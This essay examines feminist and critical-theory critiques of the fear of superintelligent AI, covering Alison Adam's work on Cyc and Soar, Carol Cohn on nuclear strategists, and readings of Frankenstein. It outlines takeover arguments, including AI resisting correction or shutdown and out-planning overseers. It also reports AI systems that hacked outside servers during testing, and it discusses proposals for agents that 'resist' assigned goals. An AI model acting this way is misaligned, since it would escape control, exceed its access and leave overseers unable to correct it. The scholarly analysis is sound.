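# Feminist and critical-theory critiques of the fear of superintelligent AI

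## What the critics claim, and the fear they are criticising

Some feminist and critical theorists, and a few scientists who are neither, argue that the danger people attribute to superintelligent AI comes from masculine assumptions. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field of thought, and the fear is that it would escape human control and then kill or permanently disempower humanity. The critics do not form a single school. One who calls the fear "masculinist" can mean that men are building something dangerous, while another can mean that men are imagining the danger.

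CLOT Magazine's *Lo-fi & Pinkscale*, a technofeminist essay, criticises the technological singularity itself (the supposed moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence), calling it "the distillation of capitalist patriarchy". The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker instead criticises the people who tell stories of AI takeover. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that these stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and he considers the machines no more sinister than table saws.

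A masculinist outlook, as the term is used here, treats traits that a culture considers male, such as mastery and detachment, as the norm for everyone. Women can hold this outlook too. Critical theory is scholarship on whose power a body of ideas reflects and serves. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for example, traces how early speculations about runaway machine intelligence were repeated until the future they described seemed self-evident.

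Most of the feminist writers treat gender as a set of cultural norms and discuss the sex of individual people only indirectly. *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) focuses on structural power, the reasons some people experience privilege and others oppression, and borrows the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's phrase "matrix of domination" for the way sexism, racism and other systems interlock. Counting the men in AI laboratories therefore cannot settle whether the laboratories' outlook is masculinist, since a team of women could build to the same norms. The distinction also gives grounds for criticising well-meant remedies. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that a powerful AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, a columnist at TechCentral.ie called the metaphor sexist, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women.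 Pinker, by contrast, explains the will to dominate by natural selection and testosterone, so a theorist who thinks gender is a social structure cannot simply borrow his argument, even if they welcome its conclusion.

### The AI-risk case and where it stands

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out roughly how AI-risk researchers think advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, so a capable system is likely to end up with goals that differ from ours, much as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat. Whatever its goal, the system will have reasons to keep running, gather resources and resist having its goal changed, a tendency called instrumental convergence. If AI systems can also improve themselves, their abilities may quickly pass ours. People would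 then notice the system doing the wrong thing, try to correct it or switch it off, and find that it could out-plan them. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

In this literature, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The control problem is how to keep an AI more capable than its makers from acting against them. Researchers fear that failing at both would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

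*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so and because they trust the AI. Nearly all the gender-based criticism concerns the active form. It applies much less to the passive form, which results from human failings and doesn't require the AI to have any ambition.

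By late 2026 the worry had become mainstream among laboratories and governments. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its system broke into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that humanity may lose control over AI that improves itself without constraint. The US government has acted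 on the concern only lightly, choosing a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine the most advanced models before release, as TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes. It has also moved to limit state regulation.

Researchers' estimates of the danger are personal judgements, and they do not all refer to the same event. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even, but only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, told TVW that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance of AI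 killing everyone at around 10%.

Plenty of informed people reject such figures. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and a habit of describing AI in human terms. They gathered the papers in September 2024, so the review does not cover later work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) went further, claiming that none of the preconditions for a superintelligence catastrophe had materialised. That claim predates the intrusions of 2026 and would be hard to make so flatly now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, is more careful. It says that systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, though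 not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly".

### What each claim needs

The construction claim is that AI is dangerous because its makers build masculinist assumptions into it. Its proponents accept that there is something to fear, and they offer a cause. The claim requires, first, that a culture's outlook can pass into a machine, perhaps through the text a model learns from, the objective its engineers choose, or the idea of intelligence they are aiming at. That is easier to believe than the second requirement, which is that this outlook makes the difference between a safe system and a dangerous one, so that people with another outlook, using equally powerful methods, would build a safer machine. An AI-risk researcher will doubt the second requirement, since a machine with gentle makers and slightly wrong goals would still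 have reasons to resist correction.

If the construction claim is right, technical fixes from the same laboratories working in the same spirit will not be enough, and the remedy is to change what gets built and who decides. *Feminist and Ecofeminist Perspectives on AI* summarises two such proposals, Tanja Kubes's Feminist AI Framework and Ana Valdivia's data ecofeminism. Both resist the preoccupation with scale and speed and favour smaller, repairable systems run by the communities that use them. A believer in the construction claim could also support a halt to the most advanced AI development, and would then agree with AI-risk researchers on that policy but disagree about why the machine is dangerous.

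Critics who make the projection claim say that fear of AI takeover attributes male or dominant-group psychology to machines. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Humans got their appetite for dominance from evolution, and a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic has no such history. In an older feminist version, men see women in the machine rather than themselves. Andreas Huyssen, whose reading of Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* appears in *Artificial women*, saw in the film's evil robot woman a masculine fear of female sexuality, which men then attach to any technology that evades their control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, reports a third variant, the argument that talk of extinction expresses the anxiety of men whose status a cleverer machine would threaten.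 The study found only one speaker making this argument, so it is hardly a common position, at least in those debates.

None of these accounts of where the fear comes from can show by itself that the fear is mistaken. Someone may be afraid of a dog because of a film he saw as a child, and the dog may still bite. Critics who make the projection claim must therefore also show that nothing besides the psychology supports the prediction, which requires answering the AI-risk arguments themselves. Pinker tries to do this. He argued that engineers would build in safeguards as a matter of course, with the common sense they apply to food processors and space heaters, and that they would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". The premise about time now looks weak. His point that being smart is different from wanting something has held up better, and most AI-risk researchers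 would agree with it, but they deny that a system needs an appetite for power before it has a reason to seek any. In any case, the policy that follows from the projection claim is modest. It is to treat AI as an ordinary product, with ordinary safety engineering, and to stop worrying about rebellion.

The priority claim is that talk of superintelligence favours the worries of powerful men over harms that other people already suffer. People can hold it without saying whether the danger exists. Dame Magazine's *The Well Actually* (2023) says AI commentators care most about what "interests and implicates nerdy white dudes" and much less about exploitation in the Global South, AI's energy use, or racial and gender bias. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a similar charge in terms of class and expertise. It argues that debate about a hypothetical rogue system pushes aside questions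 of who owns the data and who gets the profits, and favours the authority of industry insiders over democratic deliberation. Many people who make this general complaint about insiders do not make the further claim about men.

This criticism depends on fear of superintelligent AI in practice drawing attention, money and legislation away from other concerns about AI. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, looked for evidence that talk of such risk had driven up investment in AI and found none; the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, complain of a "false appearance of scarcity", as though a society could attend to only one of the two concerns. Their reply is too quick, because a legislature's time is limited. Still, alarm about takeover has not driven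 other worries out of the public's mind. In November 2026, after months of such warnings, NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of US voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. But the poll is weak evidence about budgets and bills, where the critics think the crowding out happens.

The priority claim supports directing policy towards present harms. *The Gender Code* (2025) objects that risk-based rules tend to treat AI harms narrowly and as harms to individuals, and it favours rights-based approaches, public participation and structural reform instead.

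### Where the claims collide

The construction claim and the projection claim cannot both be true of the same danger. If men have built a drive to dominate into AI, people who fear domination by AI are afraid of something real. A feminist redesign would have nothing to remove from the machine if the danger were only projected.

A critic can call the fear of a takeover a projection and still say that AI has a masculinist design flaw, but each way of holding both claims gives something up. She can say that the takeover is a fantasy and that the design flaw is a separate matter, such as biased hiring software or surveillance. This is consistent, but the claim about design then has no bearing on superintelligence. Or she can say that men fear being treated as they have treated others, and that they are right to, because they are training machines on their own record. The fear is then a forecast,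 and the charge of projection becomes an explanation of why men were quick to see the danger. The best-known text to combine all three claims, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* (2018), is a hoax that Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote under the name of a scholar who does not exist.

The priority claim can be combined with either of the other two, but how much further argument it needs depends on which. Combined with the projection claim, it needs almost none, since time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted. Combined with the construction claim, it raises the question of which harm to address first, and the answer may be that the same people and habits are behind both the present harms and the future one. The priority claim can also stand alone. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Alex Krasodomski (2026) wants governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously but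 also to refuse it as cover for entrenching American laboratories. A critic who takes the warning seriously has to compare the size of the future harm with that of the present ones. Someone who accepts even a one-in-ten chance of extinction cannot rank it last merely because it is uncertain, so critics who want to rank it last mostly end up disputing the probability.

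## The argument that masculine ideas of reason are built into AI

Critics who say that masculine ideas of reason are built into AI have to explain how a group's outlook could get into a machine. They take their explanation from feminist philosophers of science, who had been asking since the 1970s whether the place of physicists and biologists in society can affect what they discover, even when they follow their methods honestly.

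### Mastery, standpoint and the view from nowhere

Evelyn Fox Keller, who trained as a physicist before turning to biology and its history, argued in *Reflections on Gender and Science* (1985) that ideas about masculinity had shaped science. Francis Bacon, an early champion of experimental science, had described science as a marriage in which the mind would master nature, and Keller thought this image remained influential after his death. In her account, Western culture came to see detachment and control as the marks of both a good scientist and a proper man. *Philosophy of Technology from a Cyberfeminist Perspective* (Mitrofanova, 2025) summarises her view of the result: science favours researchers who look for isolated causes in the name of utility and control, and who mistake the experience of a small privileged group for everyone's. Keller did not conclude that science is false. She admired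 the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who got to know her maize plants one by one and discovered that genes can move about on chromosomes. McClintock did not regard this as a woman's way of doing science.

The philosopher Sandra Harding is the best-known defender of standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can easily know, and that those with little power often notice what the powerful overlook. For example, a cleaner knows things about an office that its manager does not. Harding also proposed a stricter test of research, called strong objectivity. Ordinary checks catch one scientist's errors but miss assumptions that the whole field shares, so she wanted researchers to examine their own background assumptions as critically as their data. In a passage that Mitrofanova quotes, Harding asks scientists to consider "the social location of our own research"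 as part of the evidence for their claims.

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, gave the idea its most general form in 1988. Her view, situated knowledge, is that people always produce knowledge from some social and bodily position, and that a claim to see everything from nowhere hides the position of whoever makes it. She did not think this made all opinions equal. Someone who admits where she is looking from can be asked what she might have missed. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, Vendramin starts her thinking about AI from Haraway's point that something impersonal may still depend on an observer. People can easily forget that a computer's answer has an author, because no author is visible.

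These philosophers disagree about the remedy. Alison Adam and Chloe Furnival, in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity* (1995, online 2010), reject the view that applying ordinary scientific procedures more strictly would remove sexism, because doing so leaves the masculine norm in place. They also doubt that oppression gives women a more accurate picture of the world. They are most sympathetic to Haraway's side, which gives up the search for a single true account, though they worry that it could lead to "anything goes". This worry matters especially for the construction claim, because a critic who says that AI is dangerous means that it is dangerous for everybody, and her claim must hold from more than one standpoint.

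### Cyc and Soar

Adam, a computing lecturer in Manchester, made the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). She examined symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as symbols and the computer reasons about them using rules. She concentrated on Cyc and Soar, two ambitious systems of the 1980s.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply the common sense missing from the expert systems of the time, which were programs that gave advice in a narrow field such as medicine or tax. A medical program might ask a male patient whether he was pregnant. Lenat's team set out to type in the millions of things that everyone supposedly knows, such as that if you are in Manchester, your left foot is in Manchester too. Adam and Furnival quote Lenat's hope that by 1999 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc running on it.

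The engineers had to decide what counted as common knowledge. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022), a reassessment of Adam's book, discusses one of the entries she picked out, which states that an American driver is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles per hour over the limit. The engineers stored this as "knowledge" rather than "belief". Adam replied that a driver's chances also depend on gender, age, race and the type of car, so the engineers had generalised from what happened to people like themselves.

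Cyc distinguished between knowledge and belief. Where views conflicted, the engineers usually marked the minority view as a belief and left the other unmarked, though they allowed rival theories in fields they considered inexact, such as economics. Everything unmarked belonged to a category they named "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". The name made clear whose beliefs these were, but a person using a program built on Cyc would see only the answer. If her experience differed from the builders', she could not contest that answer. Philosophers often write knowledge in the form "S knows that p", where S is any person and p is any fact. Adam objected that Cyc's designers had put themselves in the place of S and then left S out.

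Soar, which Allen Newell and his colleagues developed, contained much less knowledge. It was a general problem-solver that searched through possible steps from the present state to a given goal. Its strategies came from studies of how people solve problems, but Keyes and Creel report that the people in those studies were a few young men at one American technical college, working alone on artificial puzzles. The researchers did not think it mattered who the subjects were, and they treated individual effort towards a fixed goal as a precondition of rational problem-solving. Because the students could not ask one another for help, Soar had no model of asking for help.

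Adam also objected to the kind of knowledge these systems could hold. Her article *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge* (1995) distinguishes "knowing that" from "knowing how". You can know that a bicycle has two wheels without knowing how to ride one, and a list of sentences will not teach you. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had already argued that much human understanding comes from having a body and growing up among other people. Adam also asked who does the work that depends on such understanding. Her paper with Furnival cites the sociologist Hilary Rose, who argued that philosophers had made women's work of looking after children and adults invisible by identifying knowledge with the mind. *Expert Systems*, a student project on Adam's book, gives her example that Soar could handle a chess problem but would fail to work out how to get dinner cooked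 and the children home from school.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman found the same preference for explicit reasoning among people who designed office machines. Bell, Broad and colleagues, in *Gender and Artificial Intelligence*, describe her research at Xerox's laboratory in California, where designers assumed that a user forms a plan and then carries it out. Suchman saw people working out what to do as they went along, using whatever the situation offered. She called this situated action. Her finding gives Adam's argument some practical support, since a machine designed for users who follow a plan will confuse those who don't.

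Adam showed convincingly that the designers of Cyc and Soar treated a narrow group's knowledge as universal, and the builders of Cyc came close to admitting it. Her case that this knowledge was specifically masculine is weaker. Her speeding example is about race, age and cars as much as gender, and the trouble with Soar's sample could equally be that it consisted of students, or Americans. To show that Soar reasoned like a man, she would need a comparison with how women solve the same problems, and neither she nor Newell had one. Her argument that the outlook is masculine depends mainly on the older association of men with the mind and women with the body. That association is a real part of cultural history, but it is less direct evidence than the category names in Cyc.

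Another difficulty with appealing to women's own way of thinking is that there may be no fixed feminine reason for engineers to build into AI. Jack Halberstam's *Automating Gender* (1991) revisits the paper in which Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. Turing introduced the test with a parlour game in which a man tries to convince an interrogator, through written answers, that he is a woman. For Halberstam, the game shows that gender, like machine intelligence, is a learned imitation, performed until it looks natural.

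The sociologist Judy Wajcman's version of the claim avoids this problem. She holds that gender and technology shape each other, so that ideas of manliness influence what people build, which in turn influences what counts as manly. AI's early history fits this reasonably well. Bell and colleagues point out that the cyberneticians, who studied feedback and control just before AI became a field, included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson and looked for intelligence in the relations between the parts of a system. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, described a "10 man study" and listed forty-eight interested people, all men. Researchers in the field that came out of the workshop took logic and chess as their models of intelligence, though the field could have developed differently.

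Adam and Furnival showed that a different outlook can lead to a different design. Furnival built a small prototype that advised people who suspected their employer of sex discrimination. Legal programs of that period usually predicted whether a case would win, but hers retrieved similar past cases and left the decision to the user, on the grounds that many women had learned to distrust their own judgement and did not need a machine to overrule it. Adam and Furnival did not have the time or money to test the prototype on the public, so it is unknown whether the design was better.

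### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Feminist writers had already studied nuclear weapons, a field in which men with a very masculine way of talking were in charge of something that could kill most of humanity. In *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983), Brian Easlea, a physicist who became a historian of science, argued that a masculine drive to conquer nature and outdo rivals had helped to produce the nuclear arms race. Part of his evidence was that the bomb-makers spoke of the weapons as their babies, and that Edward Teller telegraphed his colleagues that it was a boy when the first hydrogen bomb test succeeded in 1952.

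In 1984 Carol Cohn attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy for college teachers, then stayed for about a year as an observer at a university centre where specialists worked on nuclear weapons and arms control. She described the experience in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). The specialists were mostly likeable men who talked calmly about "clean bombs" and "collateral damage". They also used a good deal of sexual imagery, much of it about penetration. Cohn warned against inferring the men's private motives from this imagery, because they had taken it from the wider culture.

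She was more disturbed by what happened when she learned the language. She found it quick and enjoyable to speak. If she used ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant, but if she used their terms, she could no longer say what she had come to say. The vocabulary had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability". She concluded that the language's point of reference was the weapons instead of the people they would kill. A strategist could therefore discuss the survival of missiles at length without mentioning the dead, and feel that he was being realistic.

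Cohn and Easlea make it hard to argue that a danger must be imaginary because the experts who discuss it belong to a masculine culture, since the missiles such experts planned for were real. But the nuclear precedent does not fully support the construction claim either, because a hydrogen bomb designed by gentle people would have been just as destructive. The culture could instead affect how many bombs governments built, how they planned to use them, and whose objections sounded serious. Even for these effects the evidence is only suggestive, since Cohn had no mixed or female-led group of strategists to compare with the men she observed.

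The analogy with AI has two further limits. By 1984 no one needed convincing that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, whereas informed people still disagree about whether a superintelligence could escape control. On the other hand, an AI system, unlike a bomb, can be trained to pursue goals. If designers' assumptions affect those goals, the construction claim describes a way AI could become dangerous that did not apply to the bomb.

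### From hand-typed facts to trained models

Almost nobody now builds leading AI systems the way Lenat did. A language model learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text, and no engineer labels each sentence as knowledge or belief. Keyes and Creel think this has made Adam's question about whose knowledge a system represents more pressing. Developers train on what is free and plentiful, such as Wikipedia, Flickr photographs and huge collections of web pages, and these over-represent some people. Keyes and Creel cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "business attire" returned only white men in suits. Users saw these results even though the search company had not written a rule that business people are white men.

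This part of Adam's argument applies well to language models, in which researchers have measured many such biases. Her point about contesting the system's view applies less well. Cyc had one official picture of the world, while a language model has learned from people who disagree about nearly everything, and it can usually state the case for a minority view if asked. But the user has to know to ask, and the company decides which texts to collect and which answers to reward in training, so the authority that Adam found in the knowledge engineers now belongs to fewer, much larger organisations.

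The argument about the body needs the most revision. If Dreyfus was right that common sense requires a body, a program trained on text should be hopeless at everyday reasoning. Language models are still uneven, but they handle many of the everyday questions that expert systems could not answer, because people with bodies have written so much about cooking, nursing and getting children to school. Describing how to lift a patient is still different from being able to lift one. The success of language models weakens Dreyfus's argument more than Adam's. *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge* explains that traditional critics asked whether true AI was possible, while Adam's feminist argument asked whose knowledge it would represent and of what kind. A system can therefore meet the traditional critics' standard and still fail hers.

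Keyes and Creel warn that trying to fix the problem by collecting more data from women and minorities can backfire. When critics complained that facial recognition worked badly on some groups, companies used the complaint to justify adding more of those people to their surveillance systems. Keyes and Creel prefer to change who controls the learning. In federated learning, people's devices contribute to a shared model while the raw data stays on each device. Someone at the centre usually still decides what the model is for, so Keyes and Creel favour a form in which participants can set their own learning goals. They do not claim that this solves the problem, and say that it does nothing about whose knowledge society values.

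The same choices appear in AI companies' stated goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It argues that no definition can be neutral, because calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out, or at least ranks lower, work that nobody pays for. An influential framework called "Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks without explaining why. By contrast, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Some leading definitions still omit bodily and domestic skill, thirty years after Adam complained that AI had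 no place for it.

Yet the definitions do not all share one masculinist ideal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to treating intelligence as the property of an isolated individual, but they note that Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book on AI risk, does not. He counts firms, gossip networks and humanity as a whole as things that can be intelligent.

### Unjust, incompetent or catastrophic?

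Even if Adam and her successors are right that AI systems leave out much of what women, carers and less powerful groups know, most of the harm they document is unfairness or error. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), a submission on risk management from the organisers of Queer in AI, blames the exclusion of marginalised people for systems that are "less useful and even harmful to minoritized groups". Its examples include a Google product that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 and an Amazon tool that matched several Black members of Congress with criminals. These failures are serious, but they are different from a machine outwitting everyone who tries to switch it off. Taken alone, incompetence is a reason to think a takeover less likely, since a system that misunderstands people will find it harder to deceive them.

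A defender of the construction claim can answer that a system's competence may be uneven: it could be excellent at planning and writing software but poor at understanding what matters to the people its plans affect. If its makers told it to pursue what a few engineers value, it might sacrifice whatever they forgot to mention. AI-risk researchers have the same fear, which they illustrate with the story of King Midas. A wider group of designers would probably forget less. But the argument has a gap, because Adam's critique is mainly about what a system knows, while the fear of takeover is about its goals. A superintelligence could know everything that nurses and mothers know and use it to pursue its own goals, so adding neglected knowledge would not make it kinder.

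Adam's criticism of autonomy has a more promising link to loss of control. Drawing on the philosophers Annette Baier and Lorraine Code, she argued that people become knowers by depending on others, from childhood on. Engineers who model a machine on human intelligence should therefore stop treating self-sufficiency as the ideal. Keyes and Creel add that businesses have long had a financial reason to remove human discretion from their processes. A company that values a system for acting without supervision will be inclined to give it more access and fewer checks, and will then have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. A team that considered dependence normal might build systems that stop and ask, which would be safer in that respect, although ordinary caution could lead to the same design without feminist theory.

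Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find a related assumption in the usual definition of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. They call this assumption the instrumentality thesis and connect it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is an extremely clever machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The critics suggest that if engineers accept that intelligence has nothing to do with choosing good goals, they will build machines that pursue an assigned goal and cannot question it. The danger Bostrom describes would then come partly from an idea of reason that he and the engineers share.

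An AI-risk researcher can accept part of this argument. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose account of the field's "standard model" the paper quotes, thinks it is a mistake to build machines that pursue fixed objectives. But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom is not recommending the paperclip machine. If we redefined intelligence to include wisdom about goals, the paperclip machine would no longer count as intelligent, but that would not make it impossible to build or take away its ability to plan.

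As an alternative, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues invite readers to imagine agents that could judge whether an assigned goal was worthwhile and, if it was not, decide "whether to resist" it. This is appealing when a tyrant assigns the goal, but it is also close to what people who worry about the control problem fear, because a machine with bad judgement would resist good instructions just as confidently. Before allowing a very capable system to refuse, its makers would need to check that its judgement was sound, and to do so while they could still overrule it.

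## Feminist readings of Frankenstein and what they say about AI

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the young scientist Victor Frankenstein gives life to a being stronger than himself without knowing what it will want, and then runs away from it. People who fear superintelligent AI usually read the story as a warning against making what we cannot control, but critics of that fear use it too. Feminist critics have argued since the 1970s about what else Victor did wrong. Some of their answers support the claim that masculine assumptions make AI dangerous, and others count against it.

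### What happens in the novel

Victor, a student at Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter soon after his mother dies. In the first edition, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, he works for nearly two years in a room cut off from the rest of the house, using bones from charnel houses and material from a slaughterhouse. Small parts slow him down, so he makes the body eight feet tall. He hardly writes home. He imagines a new species blessing him as its creator, and thinks no father could earn a child's gratitude so completely. But when the creature opens its eyes one November night, its appearance disgusts him and he rushes out. He falls asleep and dreams that he kisses Elizabeth, the cousin he later marries, and she turns into his mother's corpse. He wakes to find the creature at his bedside, holding out a hand, and runs again. The next day he finds the creature gone from his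 rooms and claps his hands for joy.

The creature meanwhile wanders into the forest, cold and hungry. He learns to speak and read by watching a poor family through a crack in their wall, but they reject him when he shows himself. He pulls a girl out of a river, and a man shoots him. Near Geneva he seizes a small boy, hoping the child is too young to fear him and can be raised as a friend. The boy screams that his father is M. Frankenstein, and the creature strangles him. He then hides the boy's locket in a young woman's dress, and she is executed for the murder. When he confronts Victor on a glacier in the Alps, he says, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He asks for a female companion as ugly as he is and promises that the two of them will disappear into South America.

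Victor wonders aloud whether the promise is a "feint", then gives in. He starts work on a remote island in Orkney and has made good progress when he reflects that he is making another being "of whose dispositions I was alike ignorant". She might be worse than the first. She might refuse to keep a bargain the creature made before she existed, or prefer human men, or bear children who would threaten the human race. Victor looks up, sees the creature at the window, and tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches. The creature kills Victor's closest friend and then, on the wedding night, Elizabeth. Victor dies pursuing him across the Arctic.

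### A birth, a theft and an empire

In an essay in her book *Literary Women* (1976), Ellen Moers read *Frankenstein* as a story about birth. Mary Shelley knew more about birth than most novelists of her time. Her mother, the feminist philosopher Mary Wollstonecraft, died days after giving birth to her. *Unmaking People* (Kakoudaki, 2018) recounts that Shelley had given birth to three children by the time the novel came out, one of whom lived only thirteen days. She dreamed of warming that baby back to life. Moers thought the novel was most original in its treatment of what follows a birth, when the creator feels revulsion and guilt at the new life and wants to get away.

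Moers's reading does little to support the construction claim. If Victor's horror is a feeling Shelley knew from motherhood, it is not a peculiarly male failing, and a woman in his laboratory might have run too. For people who make AI, the lesson would be to plan beyond the moment of creation. Victor plans the body for two years and gives no thought to what he will do once it is alive. A company can make the same mistake, whatever the sex of its engineers, if it puts all its effort into a launch.

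Anne Mellor blamed men's science. In *Mary Shelley: Her Life, Her Fiction, Her Monsters* (1988), she argued that Victor has found a way to have children without women, taking from them the one power that his society had left them. She paid close attention to how he talks about nature, which he "pursued ... to her hiding places". Mellor thought Shelley was distinguishing between two kinds of science. Erasmus Darwin, the naturalist and grandfather of Charles, observed and described nature, while the chemist Humphry Davy, like Victor, celebrated the power to change it. The argument closely resembles Evelyn Fox Keller's account of science as mastery, though Mellor's evidence comes from a novel. Suparna Banerjee's "Home Is Where Mamma Is" (2010) connects the same question about science with home and mothering.

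Of all these readings, Mellor's gives the construction claim the most support, because she traces the disaster to the spirit in which Victor works. The text partly supports her. Victor says that a study which weakens your affections is "unlawful", and that if people had kept to this rule, nobody would have destroyed the empires of Mexico and Peru. But he offers it as a rule for everyone, and he regrets his secrecy and obsession, which could make a woman just as dangerous. In WBUR's October 2025 radio discussion *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, Eileen Hunt, a political scientist who has also published as Eileen Hunt Botting, stressed that grief for his mother drives him. That motive fits badly with the picture of a cold conqueror. Yet Hunt agrees with the many feminist scholars who call it tyrannical to make a child that has no mother.

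In *The Madwoman in the Attic* (1979), Sandra Gilbert and Susan Gubar found Eve in two male characters, Victor and his creature. The novel's epigraph comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where Adam complains that he never asked God to make him. The creature reads the poem and compares himself with Adam and Satan. Gilbert and Gubar thought his situation was closer to Eve's, since he comes second, has no name or history, and learns from men's books that he is a fallen being. In their reading, the monster is what a male-dominated culture makes of those it treats as secondary. A maker of AI might therefore ask what a system learns about its own place from the texts people give it, without assuming that it inherits a male desire to dominate.

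Barbara Johnson's essay "My Monster/My Self" (1982) examines the desire to make something in one's own image, which parents share with people who write about their lives. Shelley, who called the book her "hideous progeny", was doing something of both, in a culture whose idea of a life worth writing about was a man's. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has a similar worry about machines, though Johnson was not writing about them. He told WBUR that researchers may fall into a "Turing trap" by trying to imitate people, as Victor did, instead of making tools that help people do new things. His objection is economic, since he thinks imitations concentrate wealth and weaken workers. It would hold even if no one had a psychological reason for wanting a copy of himself.

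In "Three Women's Texts and a Critique of Imperialism" (1985), the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak criticised the way feminists were choosing their heroines. She pointed out that Charlotte Brontë's Jane Eyre becomes an independent woman at the expense of Bertha Mason, the Creole wife whom Rochester keeps in the attic. She judged *Frankenstein* more favourably. She found plenty of casual imperialism in it, such as the plan of Victor's friend, in the revised edition of 1831, to assist European colonisation and trade in India. But she did not think the plot depended on it, and she resisted reducing the novel to a story about either reproduction or one woman's life. Other critics can take her argument as a warning about AI, since replacing a laboratory's male engineers with women from the same universities might change nothing for the people in poorer countries who label its data for low pay.

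Kakoudaki develops the point about race. Victor acts as though the creature's origins settled how people should treat him, much as racist theories derive a person's rights from his body. The creature never accepts this. He complains about loneliness and abuse, but never about how he was made. Because he is born an adult, he also misses the protections society gives children. Kakoudaki observes that makers in later fiction can put artificial people straight to work as soldiers, servants or sex workers because they, too, are born adults.

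### Playing God or running away

Most people who have not read Frankenstein know its moral, that men should not play God. Kakoudaki argues that this moral comes largely from the 1831 edition, for which Shelley rewrote some passages and added an introduction. In the introduction, she described a student of "unhallowed arts" and called it frightful for a human being to mock the work of the Creator. The first stage version had already pushed the story in this direction. In the 1818 edition, Victor is reckless and arrogant but does not consider his research an offence against religion. Kakoudaki thinks the later edition encourages readers to ask whether he should have started, and to forget how he behaved once the creature was alive.

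She goes a little too far in saying that the 1818 text contains no lesson about overreaching. In that edition Victor already warns the explorer Walton not to be a man who "aspires to become greater than his nature will allow". Only the religious argument came later. But Victor has a motive for giving this warning, since blaming several deaths on a noble ambition lets him avoid dwelling on how he left a newborn creature to fend for itself.

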